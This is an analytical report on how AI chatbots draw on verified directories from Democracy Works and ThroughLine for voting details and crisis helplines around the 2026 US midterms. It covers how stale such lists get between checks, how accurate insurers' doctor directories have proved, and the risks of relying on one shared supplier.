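Anthropic first used the directory through a link. Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* describes a pop-up that offered US users who asked about voting a link to TurboVote, Democracy Works' site for voters. A separate classifier and a set of rules triggered the pop-up, so it could appear even if Claude didn't mention TurboVote. In 2026, a banner in the Claude app served the same purpose. The sample banner also warned that Claude's information might be out of date, according to Bernard (2026) in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*.

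Such a trigger has to find a small share of conversations. *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (The News International, 2026) reports that 0.51% of the 250,000 US conversations Anthropic analysed were about elections or voting. At that rate, 100,000 conversations would include 510 on these topics. A classifier that caught all 510 but also reacted to 1% of the others would show about 995 unnecessary banners. An unwanted banner does little harm, so it makes sense to have the trigger respond even to uncertain cases.

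A banner leaves the model's answer in place, so a voter who has just read a wrong deadline may see no reason to click the link below it. Democracy Works argues that every extra click loses some people, which is a reason to put its data in the answer itself.

The large AI companies moved toward verified directories before the November 2026 midterms. OpenAI announced its plan in May, and the 20 October update to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) records that ChatGPT had begun showing Democracy Works' information on registration, deadlines and voting locations, with links to official sources. Anthropic announced in mid-October that Claude would begin answering from the same database later that month. In *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, Richardson (2026) says Google was also using data from Democracy Works and from state and local governments in its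 AI search features and in Gemini.

OpenAI's version works "across languages", but the documented API supplies instructions only in English and Spanish. If that is still true, ChatGPT has to translate them for users of other languages. Translation won't change the phone numbers, but it may get office names wrong, as the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test showed in Spanish.

### No before-and-after test

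No company or outside group appears to have published a comparison of accuracy with and without the directory. The closest evidence comes from tests that other groups ran around the same time for other purposes.

The voter guides that The Washington Post requested contained serious errors despite the partnerships, but the Post asked for races and candidates, while OpenAI describes its integration as mainly covering how and where to vote. Schaul and Duncan describe one error that shows how a model can bypass a directory, even one with the correct record, by taking its answer from another site. When asked about an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT cited a small website that labels much of its content as AI-generated and repeated the site's wrong congressional district.

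Bot Mutiny reports that Claude and Copilot produced three quarters of the clear errors in the study for Innovating for the Public Good, which included questions about how to vote. The answers date from October, when ChatGPT and Claude were due to change. Separating the answers by date could provide a rough before-and-after comparison, at least for ChatGPT.

States United's test from early 2026 would make a better baseline, because it took place before the integration and measured how often ChatGPT mentioned the state's election site. If the test were repeated, newer models as well as the directory could affect the results. OpenAI could separate the two effects by switching the lookup off for a random half of test questions. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a plan to compare general-purpose models with VoteMate, an assistant that uses Democracy Works' data. VoteMate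 also draws on Ballotpedia, Congress.gov and other sources, so a better score would not show how much the directory helped.

### ThroughLine and its helplines

Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all hired ThroughLine, a New Zealand startup, to direct users to crisis lines. When a chatbot detects signs of a crisis, it passes the user to ThroughLine, which finds a nearby service staffed by people. ChatGPT users can contact a local helpline with one click, according to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*.

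To enter ThroughLine's directory, a helpline must be free, confidential and available without an appointment, and a person must answer. ThroughLine scores each candidate on a nine-point scale and lists only those that pass at least stage seven. It gets the details from the helplines and goes back to them "regularly". It also tests "selected" numbers and links, audits countries and topics, and corrects entries daily when helplines report changes.

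This process is more thorough than copying numbers from a website, but ThroughLine's description doesn't specify how often it contacts each helpline or what share of numbers it tests. *Connect your global community to real-time crisis support in 100+ countries*, a ThroughLine sales page, claims that 50% of the information on some commonly used helpline sites is outdated. The figure is weak evidence because the page doesn't identify the sites or the method, and it doesn't measure the error rate in ThroughLine's own list.

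Published counts of the directory's coverage range from 1,300 helplines in more than 100 countries to 1,600 in 180 countries, according to Reuters. The counts probably differ because the list has grown. The latest count averages about nine helplines per country, but a country may count as covered even if its only line closes at night or offers only one language.

Some countries have no helpline to list. ThroughLine reports that only a quarter of countries with fewer than one million people have one, and that laws restricting suicide, which exist in as many as 52 countries, can also discourage helplines. When a country has no helpline, an empty result is accurate, and the chatbot needs another referral ready, such as an emergency number. The range of subjects covered is also limited. Reuters lists self-harm, domestic violence and eating disorders as grounds for a referral, and ThroughLine's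 founder acknowledges that people now tell chatbots about a much wider range of problems.

There is no published before-and-after test here either. In Hart's London test, ChatGPT and Gemini gave local helplines at once, as a chatbot using a working directory should, but Claude did not. Hart did not establish where any of the numbers came from, and Anthropic may not have been using ThroughLine yet. Still, a contract with a directory does not prove that a chatbot consults it in every crisis conversation.

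### How stale a list gets between checks

The interval between checks matters because a simple formula links it to the share of wrong entries. Suppose that a share r of entries changes each year and that somebody rechecks every entry every T years. An entry last checked t years ago has a chance of about r × t of having changed since. If the checks are spread evenly, the average time since the last check is T/2, so

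share of stale entries ≈ rT/2

If 20% of entries change each year, six-monthly checks leave about 5% stale on average (0.2 × 0.5 / 2). Yearly checks leave 10%, and monthly checks leave under 1%. If staff recheck the whole list on one day every six months, rather than spreading the checks out, the stale share still averages 5% but climbs from zero just after each check to 10% just before the next.

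The formula assumes that entries start out correct, that changes arrive at a steady rate, that nobody reports a change between checks, and that each check finds and corrects every change. It overstates the share of wrong entries when checks are far apart, because it counts an entry twice if it changes twice. With checks every three years, it gives 30%, but allowing for repeat changes lowers that to about 25%.

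Election data doesn't change at a steady rate, since polling places tend to change shortly before a vote. A list checked in July may be much less accurate by November than the average rate of change would suggest. Democracy Works (2026) therefore monitors changes continuously, including emergency moves and extended hours on Election Day. The share of users who get a stale number can also differ from the share of stale entries, because one wrong entry for a national helpline would mislead more people than a hundred wrong entries for village offices.

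Incomplete checks matter even more. If each check catches only a share c of the outstanding changes, some errors survive several rounds, and the stale share becomes roughly rT(1/c − 1/2). If 20% of entries change each year (r = 0.2) and six-monthly checks (T = 0.5) catch half of the changes, about 15% of entries are stale, compared with 5% if the checks caught every change.

### Doctors who aren't there

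American health insurers' directories of doctors show how inaccurate a maintained list can be. Patients use these directories to find doctors their plan covers. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, reviewed the online directories of private Medicare plans three times between 2016 and 2018. Each time, reviewers called the listed offices of more than 5,000 doctors and asked whether the doctor saw patients there, accepted the plan and was taking new patients, and whether the address and phone number were right.

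CMS found at least one error in 45% of the listed locations in the first review, 52% in the second and 49% in the third. Some errors were small, such as a wrong suite number, and would not stop a patient from reaching the doctor. Others would send a patient to an office where the doctor did not work.

CMS expected insurers to contact their doctors every quarter. If 20% of entries changed each year and those contacts caught every change, only 2.5% would have been stale. Slow rechecking alone can't easily explain error rates near 50%. CMS's reviews suggest that many entries were wrong from the start. Group practices often gave insurers a list of all their doctors and all their offices, and the insurers listed doctors at offices where they rarely or never saw patients. Asking the practice to confirm its list would not have fixed these errors.

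In 2023 the majority staff of the Senate Finance Committee called 120 mental health listings for *Medicare Advantage Plan Directories Haunted by Ghost Networks* to test whether a patient could get an appointment. They called ten listings from each of 12 plans in six states. A third of the listings had wrong information or a dead number, or nobody returned the call. The staff could make an appointment on only 18% of the calls. With 120 calls, the true rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 26%.

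The Senate staff labeled more than 80% of the listings "ghosts", but that figure measures access to care more than wrong contact details, because it includes doctors who answered the phone but had no room for new patients. The one-third figure is closer to an error rate, though it also counts unreturned calls, some of which may have gone to working offices. The 18% of calls that led to an appointment matters most to a patient. Similarly, checking that a helpline number connects doesn't show how long a caller will wait.

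These results don't mean that half of ThroughLine's or Democracy Works' entries are wrong. Both sell accuracy as their main product, while insurers list far more entries and have less reason to delete a doctor, because a long list makes a plan look attractive. But insurers also had a duty to keep their lists correct, and nobody knew how far they had failed until outsiders called the listed numbers. Only a test of ThroughLine's and Democracy Works' entries can show whether their verification process works.

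### Community services and the 211 network

Food banks, shelters and legal clinics are harder to list accurately, because small charities open, close and change their hours with little notice. In the United States, people can call 211 to reach a local organisation that keeps a database of such services. Under professional standards, these organisations should update each entry at least once a year. If 20% of entries changed each year, yearly updates would leave about 10% out of date on average, even if they caught every change. The rate of change may well be higher for services that depend on short-term grants. There appears to be no national audit of 211 listings comparable to CMS's reviews, so their error rate is unknown.

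Open Referral, an initiative to make directory information easier to share, publishes a common format called the Human Services Data Specification. Its fields are almost exactly those an AI lookup needs. They cover the organisation, its services, locations, phone numbers, opening hours, languages and area served, and version 3 adds the date when someone last checked the information.

A common format makes both correct and incorrect records easier to copy. If a shelter closes and five apps have copied its entry, all five may keep sending people there. The date field helps only if each app also copies it and rejects entries that are too old.

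### Cost and coverage

Keeping a small directory accurate takes a modest amount of labour. If a check takes 15 minutes, rechecking 1,600 helplines twice a year takes 800 hours, less than half of one full-time job. Checking all 10,000 US election jurisdictions once would take 2,500 hours, or about 16 people working for a month. Difficult cases would take longer, and staff also have to find new services, maintain the software and handle complaints. These costs are small for a large AI company but may be high for a small app maker. As simpler alternatives to full integration, Democracy Works suggests a plain link to TurboVote, and ThroughLine offers a ready-made page that a developer can add within 48 hours.

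Coverage is the more serious limit. Democracy Works covers the 50 states and the District of Columbia, but not Puerto Rico or the other US territories. It includes local elections only in jurisdictions with more than 5,000 people, according to Democracy Works' *Deliver Accurate Election Data at Scale*. Residents of smaller towns can still get information on statewide elections. Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan directory, concentrates its regular local coverage on the 100 largest cities and 200 largest school districts, and explains that many local offices publish election information too late for it to collect with limited resources. Models also recall the least about small places, so these gaps in local coverage fall where users most need a directory.

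Outside the United States, AI companies have done less. Anthropic planned a banner for Brazil's 2026 elections similar to the one for TurboVote. In 2024, the company directed British users to the UK Electoral Commission, according to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*. For many countries, a single link to the national election authority would be an easy start. Someone would have to check perhaps 200 links, which would take a few days.

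### Who chooses the entries, and who supplies them

Election law determines which office runs an election, so Democracy Works rarely has to choose between rival authorities. Choosing helplines requires more discretion. ThroughLine sensibly asks its partners to be non-judgemental and to respect callers' choices, but someone has to decide whether, say, a religious counselling line meets those standards. ThroughLine gives further details of its criteria on request. Publishing the full criteria and the reasons for each rejection would let excluded helplines challenge a decision.

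Dependence on one supplier is harder to avoid. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use both Democracy Works and ThroughLine. Grok referred Hart to the International Association for Suicide Prevention, whose *If you’re in crisis, help is available right now* sends people to ThroughLine's public directory. A wrong entry could therefore appear in several chatbots at once, and a user who checked with a second chatbot would get the same number and take it as confirmation.

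One advantage of sharing a supplier is that an election office can report a change once instead of contacting every AI company. Luis Lozada, the head of Democracy Works, argues in States United's *What Voters Deserve From AI* (2026) that taking data from the responsible jurisdiction also reduces the risk of manipulation by malicious websites. That is an improvement on open web search, but a shared directory is also a more attractive target, since a fraudster who changed one record could reach the users of several products.

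A supplier can also close, or an AI company can stop using it. Perplexity's election hub was no longer active by June 2026, Bernard reports. ThroughLine's founder runs the company from home in rural New Zealand, according to Reuters, although three of the world's largest AI companies depend on it. Those companies could keep a backup of its directory, marked with the date, to use during an outage, if they replaced it often.

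AI companies can check a supplier's accuracy themselves, for example by drawing 200 entries at random each month, calling every number and publishing the result. If ten were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 5%, with a plausible range of about 2% to 9%. The callers should get the correct details from the authority itself.
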